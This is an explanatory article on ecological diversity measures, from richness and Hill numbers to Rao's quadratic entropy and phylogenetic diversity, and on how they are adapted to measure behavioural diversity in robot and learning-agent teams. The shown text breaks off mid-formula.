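# Biological diversity indices and their use for teams of robots and learned agents

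## What diversity means in ecology and in teams of learning agents

A diversity index is a number that summarises how varied a collection is. Ecologists use them to compare forests, reefs or soil samples, to track one site over time, and to decide which places most need protection. In 2000 a roboticist applied the same mathematics to teams of robots, and in the 2020s machine-learning researchers built related measures for agents that learn their behaviour through training. The measures used in robotics and machine learning describe how differently the members of a group behave, whereas ecological indices usually describe a mixture of species.

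Even ecologists do not agree on what "diversity" means. Daly, Baetens and De Baets (2018), in *Ecological Diversity*, cite a review, then more than twenty years old, that found 85 definitions of biodiversity. They also cite the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert, who complained in 1971 that species diversity had become a "nonconcept". Hurlbert was objecting to the idea of diversity as a single quantity, and much of the confusion clears up when that quantity is separated into three.

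### Richness, evenness and disparity

Richness is the number of types present. Evenness is how equally the individuals divide among those types. Disparity is how different the types are from one another. Three imaginary communities of twelve animals each show that these properties can vary separately.

| Community | Animals | Richness | Evenness | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Six species of butterfly, with 7, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 individuals | 6 (highest) | Low | Low |
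| B | Three species of butterfly, with 4, 4 and 4 individuals | 3 | Perfect (highest) | Low |
| C | Ten butterflies of one species, one frog, one owl | 3 | Low | Highest |

Which community is most diverse depends on why one asks. A conservationist who wants to save as many species as possible would choose A. Someone who wants two randomly chosen animals to be as likely as possible to belong to different species would choose B. Community C has the widest range of bodies and ways of life, though nearly all its animals are one kind of butterfly.

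Biologists came to these distinctions one at a time. Jost (2019) writes in *What do we mean by diversity?* that they first used the word to mean the number of species. That number is the same for an oak forest with a few pines and a pine forest with a few oaks. It is also the same for ten equally common butterfly species and for ten of which nine are vanishingly rare, though the second community is in many ways closer to one with a single species. Biologists therefore had to take abundance into account. Disparity came later, and Jost makes the case for it by comparing five species of rat with a rat, an armadillo, a manatee, a pangolin and a monkey. If the species occur in the same proportions, the standard measures give both sets the same diversity.

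Daly and colleagues point out that richness assumes that a classification into types exists and is known, and that every type is equally distinct from every other. There is no agreed way to measure evenness. One influential review listed 14 criteria for a good evenness index, and some of them conflict. Most of the classical indices leave out disparity.

Other fields use different names for the same three properties. van Dam (2019), in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, calls richness "variety" and evenness "balance". Chen and Grinfeld (2024), in *Decomposing diversity into measures of evenness, similarity, and richness*, quote the researcher Andy Stirling's view that there is no obvious candidate for a fourth property. They add that what counts as "even" depends partly on disparity. If two of three species are closely related and the third is unlike either,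 equal thirds may not be the most diverse mixture, because the diversity gained by giving the third species a somewhat larger share outweighs the diversity lost by making the shares unequal.

### Species, communities and traits

In ecology, the type is usually the species. The textbook definition, the biological species concept, says that members of a species interbreed successfully and are reproductively isolated from other groups. Butlin and Stankowski (2020), in *Is it time to abandon the biological species concept?*, defend it as an aid to understanding why sexually reproducing organisms form more or less distinct clusters rather than a continuum. It suits bacteria poorly because they do not reproduce sexually. *Principles for creating a single authoritative list of the world’s species* says that no definition is universally accepted, and that taxonomists who work on different groups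 of organisms sometimes have sound reasons for using different ones. Taxonomists have still found and named species across the whole tree of life. But without an agreed definition, a taxonomist who splits one species into two can raise the richness of a forest in which nothing has changed.

A species' abundance is the number of its individuals in the sample, and its relative abundance is its share of the total. In community B above, each species has a relative abundance of one third. For plants, ecologists sometimes measure weight or ground cover instead of counting individuals.

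The community is the set of organisms that the index describes, and ecologists disagree about how to define it too. Some require only that the species live in the same place at the same time. Others, including Stroud, Bush and colleagues in *Is a community still a community?* (2015), also require the species to interact. In their survey of 100 ecologists, about 52% of the definitions included interaction, but textbooks published since 1996 had moved toward leaving it out.

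Field ecologists often draw the boundary of a community where it is convenient. Serra‐Domínguez, Ovaskainen and Abrego (2025), in *How do Empirical Metacommunity Ecologists (not) Define Local Communities*, reviewed 192 field and experimental studies of local communities linked by the movement of organisms. Among the studies that divided the landscape into separate habitat patches, 92% assumed that each patch held exactly one community, and four fifths of those gave no justification. The boundary of a robot team is easier to define because the engineer has a complete list of its members.

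A trait is a measurable characteristic of an individual organism, such as its height, its growth rate or when it flowers. In *The traits of “trait ecologists”*, Dawson, Pérez Carmona and colleagues (2021) distinguish the trait (height) from the trait value (20 cm). Their definition of a trait includes behaviour, and 83% of the 486 ecologists who answered their survey also included it. Functional diversity is the variety of traits that affect what organisms do in an ecosystem, including how they feed, grow or break down dead wood.

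Dawson and colleagues also applied a diversity index to their survey respondents, treating each ecologist as an organism and each answer as a trait. More than 99% of the diversity was within subfields, so two botanists were about as likely to agree as a botanist and a zoologist. The calculation needs only individuals, a way to group them, and a way to compare any two, so it also works for a team of robots.

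### Agents, policies and learning

In computer science, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and selects actions in response, such as a robot or a video game character. A multi-agent system consists of several agents in one environment. The information an agent takes in at a given moment is its observation, and the rule that determines its action from that observation is its policy.

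*Hierarchic Social Entropy* (Balch, 2000) describes a policy small enough to write out in full. A robot has to collect red objects and drop them in a red bin. It has four yes-or-no readings: whether a red object is in view, whether one is in its gripper, whether the red bin is close, and whether the blue bin is close. These readings have sixteen combinations, a few of which never occur because the robot cannot be at both bins at once. The policy is a sixteen-row table that assigns each combination one of four behaviours: wander, fetch the nearest red object, go to the red bin, or go to the blue bin. The table for a second robot, which delivers to the blue bin, differs in six rows.

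Tables are impractical when the observation is a camera image or a list of exact positions, so a neural network is used instead. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It usually outputs a probability distribution over actions, from which the agent draws one. In *System Neural Diversity*, Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023) use a simple task in which four simulated agents on a flat surface each have to reach a goal. Each agent observes where all the goals lie relative to itself. Its network outputs an average and a spread for its velocity in each of two directions, which define the distribution from which the agent draws its next movement.

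Reinforcement learning sets the agent's parameters without showing it any correct answers. The agent acts and receives a reward, which in the goal task is how much closer it has just moved to its goal. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters so that actions with a high total reward become more likely. This takes many attempts. The goal experiments used 300 rounds of training with 600 attempts each.

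Engineers often train all the agents in a team with the same network, which is called parameter sharing. Every agent's experience then improves the same parameters, so the team needs fewer attempts to learn. This produces a homogeneous team, in which all agents follow the same policy. In a heterogeneous team, agents may follow different policies, typically because each has its own network.

These labels describe the agents' policies, not their visible behavior. Two agents with the same policy often act differently at the same moment because they observe different things. An engineer can even add an identifying number to each agent's observation so that a single network contains several roles, such as defending if the number is 1 and attacking if it is 2. Bettini and colleagues warn that these roles are often brittle under real-world noise.

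Agents with separate networks can still behave alike. When the same researchers gave all four agents one common goal, the four networks learned almost the same policy. Two networks can also have quite different parameters and still act alike, so comparing parameters does not show whether their behaviour differs. The reliable way to compare two policies is to give them the same observation and measure the difference between their actions, or between their distributions over actions. This measure is called a behavioural distance.

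### Teams and populations

Researchers measure diversity in two kinds of group, and the results are easy to confuse. A team is a set of agents that act together in one environment, like the robots that share a foraging job. A population is a set of candidates that an engineer trains separately in order to choose among them. Someone who wants a single walking robot might train fifty controllers for it and keep the best, or keep several in case the robot damages a leg. The fifty controllers never meet. (Ecologists mean something else again by the word: the members of one species in one place.)

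A team needs diversity because its members' roles have to fit together at the same time. A football team of eleven goalkeepers, for example, will lose however good they are. In a population of candidate agents, diversity instead gives the engineer more to choose from, so some training methods select for diversity as well as performance. Bettini and colleagues compare their own measure, which is for teams, with six earlier approaches, four of which come from work on populations. A high score from one of these four is no evidence that the agents would divide up a job sensibly if they worked together.

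### Why engineers wanted a number

Until about 2000, roboticists classified teams only as homogeneous, if all the robots were alike, or heterogeneous, if any of them differed. A team of eleven identical robots and one different one therefore got the same label as a team of twelve robots with nothing in common. Balch objected that researchers couldn't say whether one mixed team was more diverse than another, and so couldn't test whether performance rises or falls with diversity.

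The question had become pressing because robots had begun to learn. A designer who programs every robot by hand decides how much they will differ, but in the teams Balch studied, mechanically similar robots developed their policies by reinforcement learning, and training determined how much they differed. Balch did not assume that more diversity was better, and in some of the experiments homogeneous teams outperformed diverse ones.

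Balch drew collections of twelve shapes to work out what a measure of diversity should capture. Four kinds of shape look more diverse than one, and six circles and six squares look more diverse than eleven of one and a single example of the other. Another drawing uses dots for agents and shows one moving steadily away from a cluster, which should increase the diversity. These are richness, evenness and disparity again, and Balch borrows openly from biology. For evenness, Balch quotes the naturalist Edward O. Wilson on two butterfly faunas, each with a million individuals in 100 species. In one, a single species accounts for 990,000 of the butterflies, while in the other every species has 10,000. Wilson judges the second more diverse because each butterfly one meets is harder to predict.

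Classical ecological indices start from a list of species, but learned policies come with no such list. Bettini and colleagues point out that policies lie in a continuous space and shift during training, so there is no fixed number of classes to count over. A roboticist must either draw the boundaries between types or find a measure that does not need types.

In 1948, Claude Shannon published the entropy formula, a measure of uncertainty that ecologists later adopted. Edward Simpson's index followed in 1949, and Mark Hill unified both with the species count in 1973. C. R. Rao introduced quadratic entropy, which accounts for the differences between types, in 1982, and Izsák and Papp proposed it as a measure of functional diversity in 1995. Balch's Hierarchic Social Entropy, which applies Shannon's formula to clusters of similar robots, appeared in July 2000. Measures for neural policies came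 two decades later, from Parker-Holder and colleagues in 2020, Yu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues in 2021, and McKee and colleagues and Hu and colleagues in 2022. System Neural Diversity, the mean behavioural distance over all pairs of agents in a team, appeared in 2023, and a method for holding a team at a chosen value of it followed in 2024.

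## Counting species and weighing their abundance: Shannon, Simpson and Hill numbers

Most ecological indices need only a list of species and the relative abundance, or share, of each. In a community of S species, p₁ is the share of the first species, p₂ is the share of the second, and so on, and the shares add up to 1. Ecologists use this list to compute four classical indices: richness (which is S), Shannon entropy, the Gini-Simpson index and Berger-Parker dominance.

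### Uncertainty, encounters and dominance

Shannon entropy measures how hard it is to guess the species of a random individual. The formula is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where Σ means "add up over all species" and ln is the natural logarithm. With a single species there is nothing to guess and H is 0. With S equally common species H is ln S, the highest value S species can give. If the logarithm has base 2, the unit is the bit, and Jost, in *Entropy and diversity* (2006), describes H as the smallest average number of yes-or-no questions that will identify the species. Eight equally common species take three questions, because each answer can halve the list of candidates.

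Shannon derived the formula from three conditions for a measure of uncertainty. It should be continuous, so that a tiny change in the probabilities causes only a tiny change in the value. When all outcomes are equally likely, it should grow with the number of outcomes. Breaking a choice into steps should not change the total. Suppose that half the trees in a wood are pines of one species and half are oaks, and that two thirds of the oaks are red and one third white. The uncertainty about pine or oak is 0.693. The uncertainty about which oak is 0.637, but it applies to only half the trees, so it adds 0.318. The formula gives the same total, 1.011, when applied directly to shares of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

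Shannon proved that only this formula meets all three conditions, apart from a constant factor, which depends on the base of the logarithm. Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and Diversity*, proves a later version by Dmitry Faddeev that needs only continuity and the rule about steps. The growth condition is then needed only to make the constant positive. These theorems are a good reason to use entropy to measure uncertainty but a weaker reason to use it to measure diversity, since none of the conditions requires a community with twice as many equally common species to score twice as high.

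The Gini-Simpson index is 1 − Σ pᵢ², the probability that two individuals drawn at random with replacement belong to different species. Simpson's original index was Σ pᵢ², the probability that they belong to the same one. Hurlbert, in *The Nonconcept of Species Diversity* (1971), calls a close relative of the Gini-Simpson index the probability of interspecific encounter. He finds an early form of the idea in the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace, who wrote that a traveller in the Amazon might walk half a mile before meeting a second tree of the same species. The Gini-Simpson index levels off quickly as species are added, with two, ten and a hundred equally common species giving 0.50, 0.90 and 0.99.

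Berger-Parker dominance is the share of the most common species. It is high when diversity is low, so ecologists often use its reciprocal instead.

### Effective numbers of species

These indices are hard to compare because they have different scales. Jost gives the example of a community with a richness of 100, a Shannon entropy of 3.91 and a Gini-Simpson index of 0.967. Jost puts the indices on one scale by converting each value to the number of equally common species that would produce it. The entropy converts to 50 species, because ln 50 is 3.91, and the Gini-Simpson index converts to 30, because 1 − 1/30 is 0.967. The large drops from the actual 100 species are a sign that a few species dominate the community.

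The same procedure gives a general formula. Many indices depend on the abundances only through the sum Σ pᵢ^q, where q is a number called the order. For D equally common species, each with a share of 1/D, that sum is D × (1/D)^q, or D^(1−q). Setting this equal to the sum for the real community and solving for D gives

D = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

This is the Hill number of order q. At order 0 every term in the sum is 1, so D is the richness. At order 2 the formula becomes 1/Σ pᵢ², the inverse Simpson index. At order 1 the formula is undefined because the exponent would be 1/0, but D has a limit as q approaches 1. The logarithm of D is ln(Σ pᵢ^q) divided by 1 − q. The numerator and denominator both approach zero, and the ratio of their derivatives approaches −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is the Shannon entropy H, so D approaches exp(H). As q grows without limit, the most common species outweighs all others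 in the sum, and *Information Geometry for Maximum Diversity Distributions* (Eguchi, 2024) shows that D approaches the reciprocal of Berger-Parker dominance.

Leinster derives the same formula from rarity, defined as one divided by a species' share of the community, so a species with a share of one hundredth has a rarity of 100. A Hill number is the average rarity of the individuals in the community. The average is arithmetic at order 0, geometric at order 1 and harmonic at order 2. Very rare species raise an arithmetic mean far more than a harmonic one, so D falls as q rises, unless all species are equally common, when D equals S at every order. Jost points out that orders below 1 give extra weight to rare species and orders above 1 to common ones, while order 1 weighs each species exactly by its frequency.

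The table shows the formula's values for the three communities of twelve animals from the previous section and for the two butterfly faunas that Balch quotes from Wilson.

| Community | Order 0 (richness) | Order 1 (exponential of Shannon entropy) | Order 2 (inverse Simpson) | Infinite order (inverse Berger-Parker) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 7, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 6 | 3.86 | 2.67 | 1.71 |
| B: 4, 4, 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
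| C: 10, 1, 1 | 3 | 1.76 | 1.41 | 1.20 |
| Wilson's even fauna | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Wilson's uneven fauna | 100 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.01 |

In Wilson's uneven fauna, the dominant species has a share of 0.99. If the other 99 species divide the remaining 10,000 butterflies equally, each has about 101 and a share of about 0.0001. The common species contributes 0.010 to the entropy and the rare ones together contribute 0.092, for a total of 0.102. The exponential of that total, 1.11, is the diversity of order 1, so the even fauna is about 90 times as diverse as the uneven one at this order. For order 2, the common species contributes 0.9801 to the sum of squares and the rare ones together contribute about a millionth, so the reciprocal is 1.02.

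Community A has twice as many species as B and a higher Hill number at order 1, but the even community B has the higher Hill number at order 2. Community C has the lowest Hill number from order 1 onwards, despite its frog and owl, because Hill numbers don't account for how different the species are, as the measures in the next section do.

Leinster recommends plotting D against q, which gives a curve called a diversity profile. The profile for the world's great apes starts at 8, the number of species, and drops almost at once to just above 1, because 99.99% of great apes are human.

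### The replication principle

Jost argues that biologists mistook entropies for diversities. Most people would agree that a community of sixteen equally common species is twice as diverse as one of eight, but its Shannon entropy is only a third higher, at 4 bits rather than 3.

Hill numbers avoid this because they obey the replication principle. If several equally large communities have the same pattern of abundances but share no species, their combined diversity is the diversity of one multiplied by the number of communities. Pooling two such communities doubles the number of terms in the sum Σ pᵢ^q and halves each share, which multiplies each term by 2^(−q). The sum is therefore 2^(1−q) times as large, and the exponent 1/(1−q) turns that factor into 2. The same pooling raises Shannon entropy by only ln 2, about 0.69, whatever its starting value.

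Leinster adapts two of Jost's examples to show the practical consequences of measuring diversity by Shannon entropy. In the first, a plague that kills off 90% of a continent's million equally common species lowers the entropy by 17%, yet losing one species from a community of four equally common species lowers it by 21%. In the second, an oil company plans to destroy all wildlife on half of sixteen equal islands. Each island has an effective number of four species, and no two islands share any, so the effective number for the group would fall from 64 to 32. The company's lawyers can argue that 83% of the "diversity" will survive, because ln 32 is 83% of ln 64. By the same arithmetic, the environmentalists' lawyers can argue that the islands to be destroyed contain 83% of the "diversity".

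The same problem occurs in real studies. Jost writes that if Shannon entropy drops from 4.5 to 4.1 after a treatment, researchers usually call the difference small and test whether it is statistically significant. However, the effective number of species has dropped from 90 to 60.

Leinster also proves that the Hill numbers are the only abundance-based measures of diversity that satisfy the replication principle and five further conditions. *The Hill numbers synthesize and generalize measures of trait polygenicity* applies this result to genetics, to measure how many DNA variants effectively contribute to a trait. The 2026 paper notes that another recent measure of polygenicity fails the replication principle unless the variants contribute equally, so the principle rules out measures that otherwise look reasonable.

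Jost nevertheless calls entropy the most profound and useful diversity index, provided that one takes its exponential before interpreting it as diversity.

### Alpha, beta and gamma diversity

Ecologists often want to know how much of a region's diversity lies within each place and how much comes from differences between places. Alpha diversity is the average diversity of the individual communities. Gamma diversity is the diversity of all the communities pooled. Beta diversity is gamma divided by alpha, and can be read as an effective number of distinct communities. For N communities of equal size, it ranges from 1 if they are identical to N if they share no species.

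Jost derives the division from Shannon's formula. The average entropy within communities and the entropy between them add up to the total entropy, so their exponentials multiply to give the exponential of the total. One must average the entropies before converting them, because a direct average of Hill numbers can exceed the gamma diversity. There is no agreed way to average the Gini-Simpson index across communities of unequal size, and Jost advises against using it for them.

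Raw indices can make very different communities look alike. If one community has fifty equally common bird species in Costa Rica and another has fifty different ones in Indonesia, each contains half of the pooled species, but 85% of the pooled Shannon entropy and 99% of the pooled Gini-Simpson index. Jost found the same distortion in a survey of 11,696 butterflies from the canopy and understory of a South American rainforest. On average, a species was more than 30 times as common in its preferred layer as in the other. Yet the ratio of the average Gini-Simpson index within layers to the pooled index was 0.95, which most ecologists would take to mean that the layers were nearly identical. With Hill numbers of order 2, the ratio was 0.59, which corresponds to a beta diversity of about 1.7 communities and is close to the minimum ratio of 0.50 for two communities with no species in common.

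### Species that the sample misses

The formulas use each species' true share, but a field ecologist usually has only a sample. Larger samples tend to contain more species, so a difference in richness may arise only because one team spent longer in the field.

Rarefaction corrects for this by scaling the larger sample down. Hurlbert considers one collection with 70 species among 1,013 individuals and another with 65 species among 780. A fair comparison sets the 65 species against the number expected in a random draw of 780 individuals from the 1,013. For each species, the probability of missing it is the number of possible draws of 780 that leave it out, divided by the number of all possible draws of 780. One minus this is the probability of finding the species, and the sum of these probabilities over all species is the expected richness. Hurlbert gave this exact formula because an earlier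 method, by Howard Sanders, overestimated richness by 12% to 53% in four of five test collections.

Which community is richer can depend on how many animals are drawn. Three random animals from community A above belong to 2.20 species on average, and three from community B to 2.24. With six animals the averages are 3.50 and 2.91, so the order reverses. Hurlbert interpreted such reversals biologically. B is richer for an animal that moves little and meets few others, while A is richer for one that ranges widely.

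Rarefaction throws away information from the larger sample. The Chao1 estimator, which the statistician Anne Chao published in 1984, instead estimates how many species the sample has missed. If many species have turned up only once, there are probably others that have not turned up at all. With f₁ for the number of species seen exactly once and f₂ for the number seen exactly twice, the estimate is

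observed species + f₁² / (2f₂)

If a survey finds 40 species, ten of them once and five of them twice, the estimate is 40 + 10²/(2 × 5) = 50 species. If no species appears exactly twice, the added term becomes f₁(f₁ − 1)/2, where f₁ is the number of species seen once. The estimate is best treated as a minimum, because a sample can miss any number of extremely rare species.

Ecologists now apply both approaches to Hill numbers in general. *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* describes iNEXT, a software package that scales samples down or extrapolates them to a larger size, and warns that extrapolation gets harder as the target size grows relative to the sample. *From plankton to fish*, a study of marine life, used these methods to compare richness at a standard sample size for each group, from 20 individuals for phytoplankton to 15,933 for fish.

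Undersampling causes the largest errors at order 0, where a species with one individual counts as much as any other. Rare species have little effect at order 2. Hurlbert notes that Simpson's estimator of the encounter probability is unbiased for any random sample of two or more individuals, even when the number of species is unknown.

### Hurlbert's objection and the reply

Hurlbert complained that ecologists had defined species diversity in so many ways that it meant only "something to do with community structure", and that nobody had explained what a number of bits per individual meant biologically. Any index that combines richness with evenness must also weight each, and Hurlbert saw no objective way to choose the weights, and so no natural order of communities from least to most diverse. Hurlbert wanted ecologists to use quantities with a direct biological meaning, such as the encounter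 probability and the expected number of species in a draw, and hoped they would use even these sparingly.

Jost replies that diversity is a meaningful concept, but that biologists have confused it with the indices. Similarly, a sphere's radius is an index of its volume, but an engineer who used the radius in place of the volume would get dangerous results. In *Defining, measuring, and partitioning species diversity*, Tuomisto (2017) defines diversity as the effective number of types and treats the indices as measures of other things, such as entropy or probability. Hurlbert had partly anticipated this in 1971, two years before Hill's article, by converting the encounter probability into the number of equally common species that would produce it, which is the Hill number of order 2.

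Researchers who agree on a unit must still choose q, which sets how much weight rare species get. Leinster regards q as a viewpoint, with no single value right for every purpose. Plotting diversity across all values of q, as a profile, at least prevents researchers from reporting only the value that suits their argument. If one community's profile lies above another's throughout, it is more diverse whatever weight one gives to rare species. But profiles often cross. Leinster deduces from published figures for marine organisms at 16 sites on the Norwegian continental shelf that at least 53 of the 120 possible pairs do so. For those pairs Hurlbert was right, and which site is more diverse depends on how much a rare species should count.

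## Taking the differences between species into account

Abundance-based indices leave out disparity, which is how different the species are from one another. *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (Leinster and Meckes, 2015) compares a meadow of ten species of grass with a meadow of ten dramatically different plant species. The two meadows have the same Hill numbers if their species have the same relative abundances.

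A better measure needs a distance between each pair of species as well as each species' share. Leinster and Meckes use the example of a pond with one species of newt and two very similar species of frog. Suppose, with invented dates, that the family tree of the three species starts 100 million years ago, the newt's line split from the frogs' 60 million years ago, and the frogs split from each other 10 million years ago. An ecologist could define the distance between two species as the fraction of the 100 million years that has passed since they split, which is 0.6 between the newt and either frog and 0.1 between the frogs.

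### Rao's quadratic entropy

Rao's quadratic entropy, Q, is the expected distance between two individuals drawn at random with replacement:

Q = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between species i and species j, and the sum runs over all pairs in both orders. The distance from a species to itself is 0. If the newt and the two frogs are equally common, each ordered pair has a probability of 1/9, so Q is 2/9 × (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.1), or 0.289.

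If every distance between different species is 1, Q becomes the Gini-Simpson index, which is 0.667 for the pond. According to *Information as Distinctions* (2013), the statistician Corrado Gini had already used distances of 0 and 1 before Rao allowed any others in 1982.

One can also calculate Q species by species. With equal shares, the expected distance from a newt to a random animal in the pond is 0.4, and from a frog it is 0.233. Q is the average of these values over all individuals. In *Diversity in a fuzzy world*, Ricotta, Campagner and colleagues therefore describe Q as the expected distinctiveness of a member of the community, and they consider its theoretical foundation the strongest of any functional diversity index.

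Ecologists also use simpler summaries that ignore abundance. Functional attribute diversity is the sum of the distances between all pairs of species, and the mean pairwise distance is the average of those distances. For the pond, the mean is 0.433. With S equally common species, Q is the mean pairwise distance multiplied by 1 − 1/S, because Q also includes draws in which both individuals belong to the same species.

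Adding a species can lower the mean pairwise distance. With only the newt and one frog, the mean is 0.6, and adding the second frog lowers it to 0.433. The sum of the distances, counting each pair in both orders, rises from 1.2 to 2.6. Q falls slightly, from 0.300 to 0.289, if the species are equally common before and after.

### When maximising diversity removes species

For a fixed list of species, the Gini-Simpson index is highest when all are equally common, whereas Rao's quadratic entropy (Q) can be highest when some of them are absent.

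Suppose an ecologist compares the pond's animals by length instead of ancestry and squares the differences. The newt is 10 cm long and the frogs are 6 cm and 5 cm. Eguchi (2026), in *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity*, shows that Q is twice the trait's variance when the distances are squared. With equal shares, the variance is 4.67, so Q is 9.33.

Replacing the 6 cm frogs with a mixture of one fifth newts and four fifths 5 cm frogs keeps the mean length the same but spreads the lengths out more, so Q rises. The same kind of exchange raises Q for any species whose length is between those two. Q reaches its maximum of 12.5 when half the animals are newts and half are 5 cm frogs. If the pond had twenty more species of intermediate length, Q would still be highest with all twenty absent.

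Ecologists find it odd that a measure of diversity can increase when species are lost. *Rao's quadratic entropy as a measure of functional diversity* (2005) reports that this also happens in a real data set, where the abundances that maximise Q often include zeros, though it still recommends the index. The problem matters more if ecologists use the maximum as a target. Eguchi proposes comparing each site's diversity with the highest value that local conditions allow, and that benchmark is hard to defend if it leaves out species that belong there. Twu and colleagues later tried to fix the same problem in a measure for robot teams.

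Leinster and Meckes argue that removing a species can truly increase diversity. They imagine a forest with one species of oak and ten of pine, all equally common. Adding an eleventh pine species would make the forest even more dominated by pines, so diversity should fall. Removing that species should therefore raise diversity. They say that anyone who values each species for its own sake should build that into the measure by treating the species as less similar.

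This is convincing for the pines, which are nearly interchangeable, but less so for a 7.5 cm animal in the pond, which would disappear even though it is as far as possible from both extremes.

Leinster and Meckes prove that no species disappears if the distances are ultrametric, which means that the two largest distances among any three species are equal. Distances from a family tree are ultrametric if all the tips are equally far from the root. In the pond, the distances based on ancestry are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, and Q is highest with 47.8% newts and 26.1% of each frog species. Leinster and Meckes report the same shares for their own pond. These shares lie between equal thirds, which would be best if all three species were equally different, and the 50%, 25% and 25% expected if the frogs were almost identical.

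### Similarity-sensitive diversity

Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, extend the Hill numbers to include similarity. For each pair of species, Zᵢⱼ is a similarity between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (identical). From these values they calculate how ordinary each species is:

(Zp)ᵢ = Σ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ

This is the expected similarity between a member of species i and a random individual. It is high for a common species, and also for a rare one that resembles a common one. The diversity of order q is

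(Σ pᵢ (Zp)ᵢ^(q−1))^(1/(1−q))

where the sum covers only the species that are present. If different species have zero similarity, (Zp)ᵢ is just pᵢ and the formula gives the ordinary Hill number.

At order 2, the formula is the reciprocal of the average ordinariness. If similarity in the pond is 1 minus the distance based on ancestry, it is 0.4 between the newt and either frog and 0.9 between the frogs. With equal shares, the newt's ordinariness is (1 + 0.4 + 0.4)/3 = 0.6 and each frog's is 0.767. The average is 0.711 and its reciprocal is 1.41, so the pond is as diverse as 1.41 equally common species with nothing in common. The result is below 2 because even the newt shares 40% of its history with the frogs.

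When Z = 1 − d, the average similarity of two random individuals is 1 minus their average distance, Q. The diversity of order 2 is therefore 1/(1 − Q), which ranks communities exactly as Q does but is easier to interpret. Pooling the pond with an equally large and equally diverse pond whose species are completely dissimilar to those in the first raises Q from 0.289 to 0.644, but exactly doubles the diversity of order 2, from 1.41 to 2.81.

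The formula also works without species. Leinster and Cobbold suggest it for microbes, because biologists can measure how similar microbes are even though they dispute how to divide them into species. They can estimate the diversity of order 2 by repeatedly sampling pairs of microbes, averaging the similarity within pairs and taking the reciprocal. The Vendi Score, a later measure from machine learning, also uses a table of similarities.

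Different orders can rank the same communities differently, but Leinster and Meckes prove that if similarity is symmetric, a single set of shares maximises diversity at every order. The maximum value is also the same at every order. In the pond, the shares of 47.8%, 26.1% and 26.1% give every species an ordinariness of 0.687. The order only determines how one averages ordinariness, and every kind of average gives the same result when all the values are equal, so the diversity is 1/0.687, or 1.46, at every order.

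The last step of the proof uses the fact that diversity never rises as the order q increases. If a community has the same diversity at every order, and no other community is more diverse at order 0, then no other community is more diverse at any higher order either, because its diversity cannot rise above its value at order 0. The harder part of the proof is to show that such a community always exists.

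The theorem also means that changing the order cannot bring back a species that Q eliminates. If the squared differences in length are divided by 25, so that the largest distance is 1, and Z is again 1 − d, equal shares of the three species have a diversity of 1.68 at order 0. Newts and 5 cm frogs alone have a diversity of 2, even though rare species have the most influence at this order. To keep the 6 cm frog, an ecologist has to change the similarities.

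### Numbers equivalents and functional Hill numbers

"Numbers equivalent" is another name for the effective number of species. For Q it is again 1/(1 − Q), but the formula only works if distances range from 0 to 1. With squared lengths, the pond's Q is 9.33, and the formula gives a meaningless negative number.

Ricotta and Szeidl, and later de Bello and colleagues, avoided this by dividing all distances by the largest one. With this scaling, however, a measure that is supposed to reflect disparity can fall when disparity grows. Dividing the pond's ancestral distances by 0.6 makes the newt completely different from the frogs and raises the numbers equivalent from 1.41 to 1.93. But if the newt were only as far from the frogs as they are from each other, the result would be 3. As the newt moves further away, the scaled distance between the frogs shrinks and the number falls towards 1.8. Nunes,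 Alda and colleagues (2020), in *Representational Rényi Heterogeneity*, found the same kind of fall in a comparison of three states.

Chiu and Chao (2014), in *Distance-Based Functional Diversity Measures and Their Decomposition*, object that these numbers equivalents can give uninterpretable results when distances are not ultrametric. Distances based on traits often aren't, including those from all three habitats in their own data. They compare the real community with an ideal one whose n species are equally common and in which the distance between any two draws is Q, even for draws of the same species. The ideal community has n² ordered pairs, each with a probability of 1/n². They raise the pair probabilities to the power q, weight them by distance and add them up. Setting the sums for the two communities equal and solving for n gives the functional Hill number:

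n = (Σ (dᵢⱼ/Q) (pᵢpⱼ)^q)^(1/(2(1−q)))

If all species are equally different, this is the ordinary Hill number. But if all species are equally common, it is the number of species, whatever the distances between them. The pond scores 3 even though its frogs are nearly identical, and ten species of grass again score the same as ten very different plant species.

Chiu and Chao capture those differences in two companion measures. Multiplying the functional Hill number by Q gives the mean functional diversity, which is 0.867 for the pond. Multiplying by the functional Hill number again gives the total functional diversity, which is the sum of all the distances between species, or 2.6. The functional Hill number is hard to interpret without these measures. If 80% of the animals are newts and 10% belong to each frog species, the functional Hill number of order 0 is 3.66, even though only three species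 are present. This is because Q has fallen to 0.194 while the total distance between species is unchanged, so the functional Hill number has to be higher to give the same total.

### Measuring diversity along a family tree

Faith's phylogenetic diversity (PD) is the total length of the branches that connect a set of species to the root of their family tree. The pond's tree has a shared trunk of 40 million years, a newt branch of 60 million, a frog branch of 50 million and two final branches of 10 million each, so its PD is 170 million years.

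Adding a species never lowers PD, and a species adds less if its relatives are already there. The newt alone has a PD of 100 million years. One frog adds 60 million and the second only 10 million. Wicke and Mooers (2026), in *Phylogeny-based metrics of biodiversity*, explain that because of this pattern, a conservationist who can save a fixed number of species gets the highest PD by repeatedly choosing the one that adds most. If some species cost more to save than others, no known fast method always finds the best set.

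PD can also indicate which species matter most. The fair proportion index divides the length of each branch equally among the species that descend from it, which assigns 73.3 million years to the newt and 48.3 million to each frog. The Zoological Society of London originally combined this index with extinction risk to rank threatened species.

The case for PD assumes that species on longer branches have more features of their own. This isn't always true, since separate lineages can evolve the same feature, as birds and bats did with wings. Wicke and Mooers write that PD matches the observed diversity of features only under specific conditions. PD also doesn't account for abundance, so a pond with one newt and a million frogs has the same PD as a pond with equal numbers of each.

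Allen, Kon and Bar-Yam added abundance in 2009 with their phylogenetic entropy:

−Σ ℓ p ln p

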